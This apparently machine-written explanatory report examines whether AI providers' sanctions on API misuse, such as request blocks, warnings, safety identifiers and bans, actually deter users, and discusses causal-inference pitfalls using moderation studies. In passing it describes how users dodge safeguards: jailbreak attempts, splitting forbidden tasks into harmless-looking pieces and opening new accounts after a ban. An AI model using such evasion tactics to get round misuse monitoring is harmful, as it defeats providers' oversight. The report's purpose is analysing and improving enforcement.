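# Do bans and warnings change what people who misuse AI APIs do next?

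## What happens when an AI company catches an account misusing its model?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell access to large AI models and set rules for what customers may do with them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, prohibits weapons development, malicious software, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. Misuse means any use of a model that breaks such a policy or the provider's terms. A sanction is any action the provider takes against a user in response, from refusing one request to permanently closing an account. Sanctions stop some requests, but any effect on what sanctioned users do next is harder to establish, and the companies publish little about it.

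Much of this use goes through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. When a pupil types a question into a firm's homework app, for example, the firm's server adds its own instructions and a secret key that identifies the firm's account, then sends everything to the provider, whose computers run the model and return an answer. The provider has a contract with the firm and can write to it, but may know nothing about the pupil beyond the text of the question. The firm is the "organisation", the customer that holds the API account, and the pupil is one of its "end users".

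A provider can act against one request, one end user, an organisation, or a person who holds several accounts. Each option requires different information and leaves the offender in a different position.

### Stopping a single request

A provider needs only the text of a request to stop it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, models that look for particular kinds of violation during a conversation. If a classifier detects a possible attempt to generate spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that shapes how the model responds. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the model from answering at all. Anthropic automatically blocks some cybersecurity requests by default, and its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gives ransomware development and mass data exfiltration (the bulk theft of files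 from a network) as examples.

As a milder measure, OpenAI may delay streamed answers, which normally arrive a few words at a time, for a user who may be violating its policies. It runs further checks during the delay, and the text begins to arrive only if the request passes.

Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says the same about its check notices. A count of blocked requests will therefore include some from biologists and security engineers doing legitimate work.

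Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes a measure between blocking a single request and removing a user's access. The company may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies, then restore the normal setting after a period with few or no violations.

### Warning and cutting off an organisation

OpenAI introduced its main procedure for API customers with its model GPT-5. It has three steps, as OpenAI sets them out:

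1. Classifiers sort requests by risk.
2. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends the organisation a warning email.
3. If such requests continue past a stated time, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model, and its requests no longer work.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* names GPT-5 in these steps, but in the June 2026 version the heading above them also covered later models.

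Suppose a few users of the homework app start asking how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Their requests score high, the API returns errors, and the firm gets an email. The firm then has about a week to find and remove those users, or filter their requests, before the app loses its AI features for everyone. OpenAI's general guidance on account warnings is consistent with this reading. A warning does not in itself suspend an account, and for some violations the customer can correct the problem by a deadline stated in the notice. OpenAI does not say how high a score must be, or how many high scores count as "repeatedly".

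OpenAI handles suspected cyber misuse differently. *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company rates High or Critical for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous abilities. When suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access while it reviews the activity, and requests return an error with the code "cyber_policy". Customers who want access back "before the 7-day period ends" must contact support, which suggests that the revocation lasts a week. If so, the customer is cut off for that week, whereas the general procedure leaves a warned customer connected for seven days. For customers with zero data retention, an arrangement that limits what OpenAI may store of their traffic, the company also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still calibrating the system,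 which may flag legitimate defensive work.

Anthropic also warns API customers, but it links the warnings to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account". Under that wording, a firm could get the same warning whether one user repeatedly tried to misuse the model or fifty users each tried once. Anthropic does not attach a standard deadline to the warning. Under its policy, it may warn a customer or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access, in no fixed order.

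Action against a whole organisation affects people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic has a review procedure for users whose own accounts are in good standing but whose organisation it has put on hold. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes how 60 employees of a company called Belo lost access to Claude at once, after an email that cited a usage policy violation but gave no details. That report does not concern the API in particular, but an API customer that Anthropic suspends is in much the same position, and its own customers are affected too.

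Google and Microsoft escalate their responses in broadly similar ways. Under the *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini API, Google first emails the customer to understand what they are doing and bring it into compliance. Google may also limit usage or suspend access temporarily, and as a last resort it may close access permanently, including to other Google services. On Google Cloud, its platform for businesses, Google may ask a customer to explain flagged prompts. It may then suspend or terminate access if the customer does not address the behaviour, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring. Google Cloud also resells other companies' models. For some of the most capable, including Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, both Google and the model's maker run automated tools over the logged traffic to look for violations.

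Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, discloses the most about what goes into the score. In July 2025, it said it weighs how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, how severe it is, and whether the pattern looks intentional, as with repeated jailbreak attempts (efforts to talk a model out of its restrictions). An AI model reviews flagged material by default, and a human may review it if the automated result is too uncertain. Microsoft then emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Microsoft lets some customers opt out of human review, but if automated review finds signs of serious abuse in their traffic, it may ask them to accept human review again to reduce the risk of later throttling or suspension.

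### Singling out an end user

Providers offer a way to avoid cutting off a whole firm over a few of its users. The firm can attach to each request a safety identifier, which is a stable code that lets the provider tell the firm's end users apart. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI recommends these codes but does not require them. It advises customers to make each code by hashing a username or email address, which turns the same input into the same meaningless string every time. OpenAI can then tell that two requests came from one person without learning who that person is.

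The identifier lets OpenAI sanction one user instead of the whole organisation. After what it calls a "high confidence policy violation", OpenAI blocks the identifier, and later requests carrying it return an error. The company says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so this is a ban in the strict sense. For now, the stated grounds are risky or suspicious biological and chemical activity. For suspected cyber misuse, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access after human review and warnings. If the organisation supplies identifiers, the revocation may apply only to the affected user. Otherwise, everyone in the organisation may lose access.

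How reliably an identifier tracks one person depends on the customer. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI accepts a session code instead, and the same visitor may well have a different one the next day. Identifiers also do not carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so the customer has to send the same value to each. Someone who signs up to the homework app again with a new email address gets a new hash. OpenAI tells customers to have controls that keep blocked users from opening new accounts, and reminds them that the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations.

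Passing on such codes is also optional at Anthropic. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* says that the codes help Anthropic pinpoint violations more precisely, and it advises organisations to warn, throttle or suspend their own repeat violators. Vercel, which runs a gateway that relays developers' requests to many providers, forwards the codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* tells customers that when a provider flags a user, the action applies to that identifier and not to the rest of the team's traffic. Anthropic's own guidance does not promise to limit action to the one user.

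A warning about the homework app goes to the firm. Even when a warning or deactivation notice concerns a single identifier, OpenAI says the organisation can route it to its own support or investigation staff. The pupil may get a stern message from the firm, an unexplained error, or nothing, and a warning the pupil never receives is unlikely to change their mind.

### Following a person across accounts

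The widest level is the person, which requires the provider to work out that two accounts belong together. Anthropic forbids anyone to get round a ban by opening a new account or using an existing one, and forbids others to lend a banned person access. It also prohibits coordinating malicious activity across several accounts. To enforce these rules, Anthropic says it has defences against fraudulent account creation and monitors harmful traffic beyond single prompts and individual accounts. If the provider misses the link between two accounts, its records will show one account where misuse stopped and another, apparently unrelated, where it began.

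### Why recorded misuse can fall

If an account sends forty rule-breaking requests one week, receives a sanction, and sends two the next week, the drop could have several quite different causes.

The user may have decided to stop. Specific deterrence, a term from criminology, is when a sanctioned person chooses to offend less because of the sanction. General deterrence is the effect of a punishment on people who only hear about it. Specific deterrence includes cases where the motive isn't fear, such as when a developer who misread the policy changes the product after a warning email explains the problem.

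Misuse may also fall only because the user has lost access, which is called incapacitation. After a ban, there can be no further violations on the closed account, even if its owner still wants to misuse the model. The same is true during a temporary revocation, and the user's behavior can reveal their intentions again only once access returns.

The misuse may have moved to another account, another provider or a downloadable model that runs on the person's own computer. This is called displacement. The first provider's figures improve, but the total amount of misuse may stay the same.

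Finally, the user may have continued the misuse in the same account but become harder to catch, for example by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. The main difficulty with such concealment is measuring it. Rewording a request after a block doesn't prove that a user is hiding misuse, because OpenAI itself advises people with permitted requests to try again with a narrower scope and without unnecessary exploit details.

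These explanations can be true at the same time, some for the firm and others for its users. Suppose the firm behind the homework app reads its warning, expels three pupils and sees its violations drop to zero. The firm may well have changed its conduct because of the sanction, which is specific deterrence. The pupils have lost access, which is incapacitation, and one of them may already be asking another app the same questions, which would be displacement. An analyst who has only the firm's total number of violations cannot tell these effects apart.

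Whether bans and warnings change what people who misuse AI APIs do next is a question about specific deterrence, but their other effects also matter for policy. A ban that only incapacitates may be well worth imposing on someone seeking help with a pathogen, if it delays them by months or denies them the most capable model. The case for warnings depends much more on deterrence, because a warning leaves the user's access unchanged. The counts of banned accounts that companies publish can't show whether bans deter, because they don't include what users did afterwards.

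## Why does a fall in misuse after a sanction not show that the sanction worked?

Suppose a company did publish figures showing that accounts broke the rules half as often in the week after a warning as before it. The warnings might still have had no effect. Misuse rises and falls for reasons unrelated to sanctions, and providers usually step in when it is unusually high, so some or all of the fall might have happened without the warnings.

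### The causal question

The effect of a sanction is the difference between what the user did after it and what the same user would have done, after the same violation, if the provider had taken no action. Statisticians write these outcomes as Y(1), the number of violations the user commits over, say, the next month with the sanction, and Y(0), the number without it. The effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0), which is negative if the sanction reduced misuse.

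Nobody can observe both numbers for one user. Once a provider has warned an account, there is no record of what its owner would have done that month without the warning. An analyst has to estimate Y(0) from something else, such as the user's earlier behaviour or the behaviour of people whom the provider left alone. According to *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025), most research on the effects of moderation is observational and done after the fact, so researchers usually have to estimate Y(0) from existing records, after moderators have already decided whom to sanction.

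A person's behaviour in the month before a violation is the most convenient comparison, but it doesn't show what they would have done after the same violation without a sanction. Someone who has just spent an evening trying to get malware out of a model may have got the code they wanted, or decided that the model was no use for it. Comparing their later behaviour with the earlier month therefore mixes the effect of the sanction with the effects of everything else that surrounded the violation.

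### Warned accounts improve without help

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 1,000 accounts each average 3 flagged requests a week. Each account's weekly count varies by chance, following a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate. The provider sends a warning to any account with 6 or more flagged requests in a week, and every customer who receives one ignores it.

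In a typical week, about 84 accounts reach 6 flagged requests and receive a warning. They average 6.6 flagged requests that week and 3.0 the next, because 3.0 is the expected number for every account in every week. Misuse among the warned accounts falls by 55% even though the warnings have no effect. Only about 7 of the 84 reach the threshold again, so the provider could truthfully announce that 92% of warned accounts did not trigger another warning the following week.

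An unusually high count tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, an effect called regression to the mean. *Implementation Science Workshop*, which discusses programmes for patients who use an exceptional amount of health care, treats each measurement as a true value plus chance. When a measurement is extremely high, the chance part was probably high too, and it is unlikely to be as high again. The patients who use the most care one year will therefore probably use less the next, whether or not they join a programme.

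People who punish others are especially likely to be misled. UNE's *Are you making the extreme behavior error?* (2014) retells how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Israeli flight instructors that praise teaches better than punishment. One instructor objected that trainees nearly always did worse after he praised them and better after he shouted at them. He had probably observed correctly, but he praised unusually good flying and shouted about unusually bad flying, and both tend to be followed by more ordinary flying. Crooked Timber's *Mean and Regressive* (2010) quotes the moral that people are "statistically punished for rewarding others and rewarded for punishing them". A trust and safety team that sees violations drop after each batch of warnings may likewise be seeing users return to their ordinary behavior, not an effect of the warnings.

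Comparing warned accounts with unwarned ones can exaggerate the warnings' apparent effect even more. In the example, the unwarned accounts average 2.7 flagged requests in the week of the warnings, because the accounts with many flagged requests that week were warned. The unwarned accounts return to 3.0 the next week, a rise of 12%. An analyst who uses them as a baseline adds this rise to the fall among warned accounts when estimating the effect of the warnings.

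*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends measuring the effect in periods when no programme was running. An AI company could take its logs from before it began sending warnings, find the accounts that would have crossed the warning threshold, and measure how far their misuse fell without a warning. The figure would be a fair guide to later years only if the company's customers and classifiers had stayed much the same.

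Regression to the mean is a reason to expect a fall, but it doesn't identify what made the count fall. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes regression as a universal statistical phenomenon that appears whenever two paired measurements are imperfectly correlated. A reply, *Scientific Misunderstanding*, objects that this makes it sound as if individuals move toward an average because of how someone has grouped them. The objection matters here because the misuse counts of real accounts aren't random draws from a Poisson distribution. A bad week usually has a cause, such as a client's deadline or a quarrel, and the misuse may end when the cause does. Unlike pure chance, such causes can last for days or weeks, which makes them harder to remove from the data.

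### Warned accounts also look worse than the rest

In the first example all accounts were alike, but real accounts differ, and those differences can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose 900 accounts average 1 flagged request a week and 100 average 6. The threshold is still 6, and the warnings still have no effect. The expected results are as follows.

| Group | Accounts | Flagged requests per account, week of warning | Flagged requests per account, next week |
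|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 56 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| Not warned | 944 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

In the week after the warnings, the warned accounts misuse the model about five times as much as the others. This is a selection effect, because the provider's rule sanctions heavier offenders more often. Nearly all the warned accounts belong to the heavy group and would have misused the model just as much without a warning. Comparing the two groups could therefore lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that warnings provoke misuse.

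An analyst who followed only the warned accounts would see a fall from 7.7 to 6.0, or 23%, and conclude that warnings work. Analysts could therefore use the same table to support either claim, though both are false. The fall is smaller than in the first example because the heavy accounts return to their own average of 6 rather than to the average of all customers.

Matching each warned account with an unwarned one that had the same record beforehand can still give a misleading result. Among accounts with exactly 4 flagged requests in the week before the warnings went out, almost all of those then warned are heavy users having a light week, while about 70% of those not warned are light users who had an exceptionally busy one. Two weeks later the warned accounts average 6.0 flagged requests and their matches 2.5, so a warning that had no effect appears to have more than doubled misuse. *Regression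 to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method* (2019) describes this problem in general terms. When the sanctioned and unsanctioned groups have different underlying averages, matching on a noisy earlier measurement selects comparison cases that were about to move back toward their own average, and that movement looks like an effect of the treatment. Matching on many weeks of history would reduce the error, since a light user rarely looks like a heavy one for months.

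Evidence from Twitter, now X, suggests that this kind of selection is substantial in practice. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 posts from a single day in September 2022, then checked five months later which accounts the platform had suspended. To find out whether suspensions were related to the labelled posts or only to the users' conduct elsewhere, they examined everything else that 9,274 users had posted that day.

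Suspended accounts differed most from open ones among users whose labelled post was harmless. In this group, the suspended accounts had a median age of 112 days, against 1,035 for those still open. They had a median of 21 followers, against 401, and had made a median of 116 other posts that day, against 15. Automated filters marked 23% of their other posts as scams, against 0.2% for the open accounts. Among users whose labelled post was hateful, the suspended accounts were also newer, at 221 days against 874, and had posted more that day.

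The kind of content in the post that Tonneau and colleagues labelled was still related to suspension after they controlled for the user's other posts, language and several features of the account. The odds of suspension were 1.7 times as high for users with a hateful post as for those with a harmless one, and 4.6 times as high for users with a scam or adult post.

The researchers did not study what anyone did after a suspension, so their results can't show whether suspensions deter misuse. But the results do show why that would be hard to study. If two users wrote equally hateful posts and only one was suspended, the two are likely to differ in how old their accounts are and how much they post, and both could affect what they do next. An analyst can't adjust for differences missing from the data, and can adjust only imperfectly for the recorded ones, because software had to classify the users'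 other posts and can make mistakes.

Outsiders also seldom know why a platform acted. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, found that the platform had suspended 97% of the accounts its authors had identified as coordinated, but only 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. It also notes that X's reasons for individual suspensions are not public. An AI API provider, however, knows its own thresholds and can at least say which recorded signals triggered a warning.

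### Comparing users with themselves

A within-user design avoids much of the selection problem by comparing each user's behavior at different times. An analyst would check whether an account that usually produces 6 flagged requests a week produces fewer after a warning, rather than compare the heavy accounts in the table with the light ones.

The usual way to do this with many users at once is a regression with user fixed effects. Imai and Kim (2016), in *When Should We Use Linear Fixed Effects Regression Models for Causal Inference*, write the basic equation as:

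Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

For an AI API, the terms would mean the following:

- Yᵢₜ is the number of violations by user i in week t.
- αᵢ is the fixed effect, a separate constant for each user that captures everything about them that stays the same from week to week.
- Xᵢₜ is 1 in weeks when the user is under the sanction, or has already received it, and 0 in other weeks.
- β is the average change in violations that goes with the sanction, and is the number the analyst wants.
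- εᵢₜ is whatever else affected that user in that week.

To estimate β, the analyst subtracts each user's average from that user's weekly figures. αᵢ is the same every week, so the subtraction removes it. This removes the effects of a user's profession, general attitude to rules and skill at writing jailbreaks, as long as these don't change during the study, and the analyst doesn't have to measure them. X never changes for users who are never sanctioned, so they contribute nothing to this estimate of β. Analysts often also add a constant for each week to remove anything that affects all users at once, such as a stricter classifier.

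Comparisons between groups and comparisons over time can point in opposite directions. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed 777,453 English conversations from 2023 in which people tried out 25 AI models. They looked for insults, threats, jailbreak attempts and similar abuse aimed at the model, using a list of word patterns and, separately, labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier. Models that apologised more often received less hostility in later turns (correlation −0.47). Within conversations, however, the odds of hostility in the user's next message were higher after an apology, 1.56 times as high by the word patterns and 2.19 times as high by the moderation labels.

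Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the differences in harassment between models to the users each one attracts. Their best evidence is the first message of each conversation, which the user writes before the model has done anything. The rate of harassment in first messages was about 36 times as high for the most abused model as for the least abused, or 15 times once they removed duplicate openings. In messages that followed a response, the ratio was about 7. Averages for each model could therefore make apologies seem to calm people down even if they had no effect.

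The within-conversation figures are not clean estimates of cause and effect either. Refusals, which this report counts as content blocks, were also followed by more hostility, with odds ratios of 1.97 and 1.84 on the two measures. Users who are already hostile may draw more refusals, so these ratios don't show that blocks make users angry. When Zeng and colleagues adjusted for whether the user's previous message was hostile, the ratios for refusals fell to 1.72 and 1.60, and those for apologies to 1.25 and 1.64. Differences between users still enter the comparison, because the data contain no user identifiers and the main model has no fixed effects for conversations. The researchers describe their result only as an association.

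### When the violation triggers the sanction

Even a proper fixed-effects analysis relies on assumptions that a warning system breaks. *When Should We Use Unit Fixed Effects Regression Models for Causal Inference* (Imai and Kim, 2019) identifies two, one of which is that past treatments do not directly affect current outcomes. If the analyst sets the warning variable X to 1 only in the week of a warning, this assumption excludes any effect in later weeks, when deterrence should appear. Keeping X at 1 after the warning avoids that problem, but in the simple equation, the warning then has the same effect in week one and week twenty.

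The other assumption, that past outcomes do not affect current treatment, is a bigger problem here. A warning system breaks this assumption by design, because the outcome is the number of violations and a high number triggers the warning. In the 2016 presentation, Imai and Kim give regression toward the mean as the example of what goes wrong when treatment follows an unusually high outcome. They also conclude that no adjustment within the fixed-effects model is enough to fix the problem.

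In the first set of made-up accounts, which all average 3 flagged requests a week and ignore the warning, the apparent effect depends arbitrarily on which weeks an analyst counts as "before" the first warning. The four weeks up to and including the week of the warning average 3.65 flagged requests, so misuse appears to fall by 18% afterwards. The analyst may instead leave out the week of the warning, since it is in the data only because it was bad. The remaining weeks average 2.7, because any earlier week with 6 or more would have brought the warning sooner, and misuse then appears to rise by 12%.

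The assumption is easier to defend when users choose the treatment themselves. *Causal inference from observational data* (2019) applies user fixed effects to LinkedIn data to estimate whether contributing to the site makes members visit more often. The method requires that a member's visits do not predict whether they later contribute, given the other information in the model. The paper suggests making this more plausible by leaving more time between measuring visits and recording the next contribution. A provider that warns accounts for crossing a misuse threshold cannot fix the problem this way, because its rule bases the warnings on misuse.

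### Looking for a jump in the trend

An interrupted time series is a within-user design that takes account of where the user was already heading. The analyst fits one straight line to the user's behaviour before an event and another to the behaviour after it, then checks for a jump or a bend between them. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, used this equation on ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit:

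y = b0 + b1·i + b2·x + b3·i·x

They counted individual comments, but weeks work in the same way. Let y be the number of flagged requests and i the week relative to the sanction, so that −1 is the week before and 1 the week after. The analyst leaves out the week of the violation and sanction itself. The variable x is 0 before the sanction and 1 after it. The coefficients then have these meanings:

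- b0 is the level that the earlier trend would reach at the moment of the sanction.
- b1 is the slope before the sanction, meaning how much misuse was rising or falling each week.
- b2 is the sudden change in level at the sanction.
- b3 is the change in slope, so that after the sanction misuse rises or falls by b1 + b3 each week.

Suppose an account has 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 flagged requests in the five weeks before a warning and 3 in each of the five weeks after. Then b0 is 7, b1 is 1, b2 is −4 and b3 is −1. If the earlier trend had continued, the account would have had 8 flagged requests in the first week after the warning and 12 in the fifth, so the analyst would estimate that the warning prevented 5 in the first week and 9 in the fifth. If an account's misuse was already falling, b1 would be negative, and the analyst would not attribute a continuation of that decline to the warning.

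The 8 and the 12 are estimates of Y(0), and they are right only if misuse would have kept climbing without the warning. Suppose the account belongs to a small marketing firm that was preparing a spam campaign. Its requests broke the rules more and more often until the campaign went out, the same week the warning arrived. With the campaign finished, the firm would have dropped to 3 flagged requests a week even without the warning. The warning's true effect is therefore zero, but the equation gives a large one.

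Srinivasan and colleagues recognised this problem in their own data, where rule-breaking had been rising before moderators removed a comment. They note that a user who posts something abusive may have reached "maximum anger", so later comments would be milder even if no moderator had stepped in.

User fixed effects don't solve this problem. The constant αᵢ can absorb a quick temper, which the user has every week, but not one evening's anger. That anger is part of εᵢₜ, and it tends to peak just before X changes from 0 to 1, because it produced the violation that led to the sanction. The same applies to a project or a deadline. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but the estimate would still combine the effect of the sanction with the effect of whatever caused the violation coming to an end.

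The opposite error is also possible. If the first flagged request marks the start of a project, such as building a phishing kit, misuse would normally increase for weeks afterwards. A warning that halved the increase would still leave more misuse after the sanction than before it, so an analyst using either design could conclude that a useful warning had failed. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs to see how similar users behave after a similar violation when they are not sanctioned for it, or not sanctioned until later.

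## How does the delayed-feedback design separate the sanction from the offence?

On ChangeMyView, the Reddit debating forum that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, moderators worked by hand and often took hours to remove a rule-breaking comment. Some offenders kept posting in the meantime. They had already committed the offence, with whatever anger or excitement went with it, but had not yet been sanctioned. The delayed-feedback design treats what they wrote in those hours as evidence of how offenders behave when nobody sanctions them.

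ChangeMyView's moderators remove comments that are rude, that fail to challenge the original post, or that break Reddit's own rules. A removal leaves the account open, so it counts as a content block, but it is also a public formal warning. The moderator usually replies to the comment to give the reason and explain how to appeal, and a third removal within six months leads to a temporary ban. Any effect of removal therefore combines the effects of losing the comment, reading the explanation and moving closer to a ban.

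Srinivasan and colleagues decided against a randomised experiment because they did not want to disrupt a forum that worked well or remove comments at random. Their design therefore had to use the moderators' ordinary decisions.

### Posting and removal as separate events

At any moment near a violation, a user is in one of the states in this table.

| | Moderators have removed the comment | Moderators have not removed the comment |
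|---|---|---|
| **User has posted the rule-breaking comment** | Behaviour after the sanction | Behaviour after the offence but without a sanction |
| **User has not posted it yet** | Impossible | Ordinary earlier behaviour |

An interrupted time series compares the bottom right cell with the top left, which differ in both the offence and the sanction. The two cells in the top row differ only in the sanction.

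The top right cell is hard to fill because the researchers could identify a violation only if a moderator had removed the comment. It was not feasible to search the remaining comments by hand for missed violations, which might also differ in kind from the ones moderators catch. Srinivasan and colleagues instead filled the cell with people whose comments moderators eventually removed, and observed them before the removal. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, which gave some of these people time to write something else.

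### From the delay to an estimate

Suppose Ann insults someone at noon and a moderator removes the comment at 3:00. Call her last comment before the removal c₋₁ and her first comment after it c₁. She posted both after the insult, so the insult itself can't explain a difference between them.

The passage of time could still explain a change between c₋₁ and c₁. Ann always posts c₁ later, and by then she may have calmed down or the argument may have ended. The window contains too few comments to fit a trend and see whether she was already calming down. People who posted at all during the window made on average only 0.2 further comments in other discussions, and 2.5 in the discussion where they had broken the rules.

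The design therefore pairs Ann with Ben, who also broke a rule at noon, perhaps on another day, and whose comment a moderator removed at 3:40. The analyst treats 3:00, when nothing happens to Ben, as a pseudo-removal and compares his last comment before it, c₋₁′, with his first comment between 3:00 and 3:40, c₁′. Both comments come after Ben's offence and before his sanction, so the change between them estimates how offenders change over those hours without a sanction.

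The estimated effect of the removal is the change in Ann's behaviour minus the change in Ben's, averaged over many such pairs:

(c₁ − c₋₁) − (c₁′ − c₋₁′)

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. In the invented example below, each figure is the share of comments that moderators eventually removed.

| | Before 3:00 | After 3:00 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users like Ann, removal at 3:00 | 20% | 8% | −12 points |
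| Users like Ben, removal at 3:40 | 19% | 16% | −3 points |

The estimated effect is −12 − (−3), or −9 percentage points. Rule-breaking in Ann's group fell by 12 points, but it would probably have fallen by 3 anyway. The analyst therefore estimates that 17% of the group's next comments would have broken the rules if moderators had not acted.

### What the two designs found

Srinivasan and colleagues had 4.2 million comments, from the forum's beginning in January 2013 to March 2018. The forum's administrators also gave them the text and details of all 22,788 comments that 43 moderators had removed for breaking the rules. These removals affected 12,481 users.

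An interrupted time series on 2,752 removals used the ten comments each person made before the violation and the ten they made after the removal, all in discussions other than the one where the violation took place. The analysis left out anyone who had posted between the violation and the removal, because the point of interruption was unclear for those people.

The delayed-feedback analysis needed the people whom the time series left out. Each had to have a comment in the window, another within a week after the removal, and a control with a similar delay. Srinivasan and colleagues had samples of 775 for comments in other discussions (one summary table lists 755) and 1,139 for comments in the same discussion as the violation. Those samples are equal in size to about 3% and 5% of all removals.

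| Behaviour | Time series | Delayed feedback, other discussions | Delayed feedback, same discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that moderators later removed | Fell | Fell relative to controls | Fell relative to controls |
| Swear words | Fell | No significant change | No significant change |
| Changing the original poster's mind | Rose | No significant change | Groups differed beforehand |
| Upvotes minus downvotes | Rose | Groups differed beforehand | No significant change |
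| Length of comments | Rose | No significant change | Rose in both groups |
| Frequency of commenting | Rose | Could not be measured | Could not be measured |

The delayed-feedback design supports the conclusion that removing a comment makes its author more likely to follow the rules. It does not support the conclusion that removal also makes the author more polite, more persuasive or more talkative, as the time series alone might suggest. For example, people wrote longer comments in the same discussion after a removal, and the increase was statistically significant, but the controls, whose comments were still awaiting removal, also began writing longer comments. Something about the course of the discussion probably explains both increases.

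The result for rule-breaking is less certain than it may appear from the table. Among sanctioned users, the fall was significant at the 0.001 level in other discussions and at the 0.01 level in the same one. The effect is estimated as the difference between their change and that of the controls, which was significant only at the 0.05 level in each. Srinivasan and colleagues plot the rates but give no figure for the size of the effect, so a moderator can't easily judge how much future rule-breaking a removal prevents.

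They are somewhat reassured by finding a fall in two samples that don't overlap, but the time series adds less support than it seems to. As they point out, the removal rate before a person's first removal is always zero, so people on their first removal can't show a fall. The fall must come from people on their second removal. By definition, these people had already had a comment removed, and in some cases that comment will have been among the ten used as the baseline.

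### Does the length of the delay depend on the user?

The comparison with Ben is fair only if the reason his comment stayed up for another forty minutes is unrelated to how he would behave next. That holds if the moderators were asleep. But if the comment stayed up because it was only mildly rude and nobody had complained, Ben may be a milder person than Ann. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption could fail on ChangeMyView. To reduce the risk, they matched each user with the available control whose delay was closest, since a comment that lasted 3 hours 40 minutes probably has more in common with one that lasted 3 hours than with one that lasted two days.

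They cite *Shaping Pro and Anti-Social Behavior on Twitch Through Moderation and Example-Setting*, by Seering, Kraut and Dabbish (2017), as evidence that delay is unrelated to behaviour elsewhere. That study of chatrooms on Twitch, a video-streaming site, found that the time between a message and a ban had no significant effect on the messages that followed. But most of the bans came within one second, probably from automated moderators, so delay varied little. The messages that followed were also mostly other people's, since a banned user usually can't post. The study therefore offers little support for the assumption on a forum where delays run to hours and the outcome is the offender's own next comment.

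A user's later comments could also prompt the delayed removal. Suppose Ann's insult goes unnoticed until she posts a second one, which someone reports, and the moderator who responds removes the first as well. Her last comment before the removal is then bad because it caused the removal, and her next one will look better by comparison. If this were common, c₋₁ would tend to be worse than c₋₁′, because Ben's comment had not prompted a removal. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the two groups broke rules at similar rates at that point, which is some evidence that this was not common.

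How the researchers selected the comments after 3:00 creates a different problem, which close matching makes worse. Ben's comment has to come before his own removal, so within forty minutes, while Ann's can come at any time in the following week. If people calm down over a day or two, Ann's next comment may be milder than Ben's just because she wrote it later, and the subtraction will include that difference in the effect of the removal. The researchers matched users on the length of the delay, not on how soon the next comment came. Restricting Ann to the same forty minutes would fix the mismatch but shrink an already small sample.

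### Do offenders see the sanction coming?

Behaviour in the window is a fair measure of unsanctioned behaviour only if people are not already reacting to a sanction they expect. Someone who has just called another user an idiot on a strictly moderated forum may expect a sanction. If they become careful at once, their comments in the window are already better than they would be on a forum without moderators, and the estimate misses that part of the deterrent effect. If they instead vent more before the moderators act, the estimate would be too high.

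Comparing with Ben helps only partly. He may also expect a removal, so any steady caution or recklessness in both groups cancels out in the subtraction. The difference measures the effect of a removal actually happening, beyond the effect of expecting one. That may be more useful to a moderator deciding whether to remove a particular comment, but it doesn't measure the effect of having moderation at all.

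Srinivasan and colleagues date the sanction from the moment of removal, but a removal can't influence anyone who hasn't noticed it. If Ann posts again at 3:05 before reading the moderator's reply, her comment counts as coming after the sanction even though she still believes she got away with it. Such mistakes make the estimated effect smaller than the real one.

### Were the matched users alike?

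The design can be checked by comparing comments made before 3:00, which should look alike on average because neither Ann nor Ben has been sanctioned yet. The comments were alike in rule-breaking and swearing, but the check failed for two other measures. Sanctioned users and controls already differed in how often they changed the original poster's mind in the same discussion, and in the votes they received in other discussions. The estimate for changing the original poster's mind was statistically significant, but the researchers rightly did not treat it as an effect of removal.

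The estimate is valid only if Ann would have changed as much as Ben after 3:00 had her comment stayed up. Passing the check is limited evidence of this, because two groups can match at one moment while changing in different directions, and one comment per person can't show how anyone's behaviour is changing. A sample of several hundred can also miss a difference of a few percentage points, which could be as large as the effect itself.

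### Did moderators judge the later comments in the same way?

This study counts a comment as rule-breaking if a moderator eventually removed it. The measure therefore depends on both what users wrote and what moderators noticed, and moderators' attention may well change at the moment being studied.

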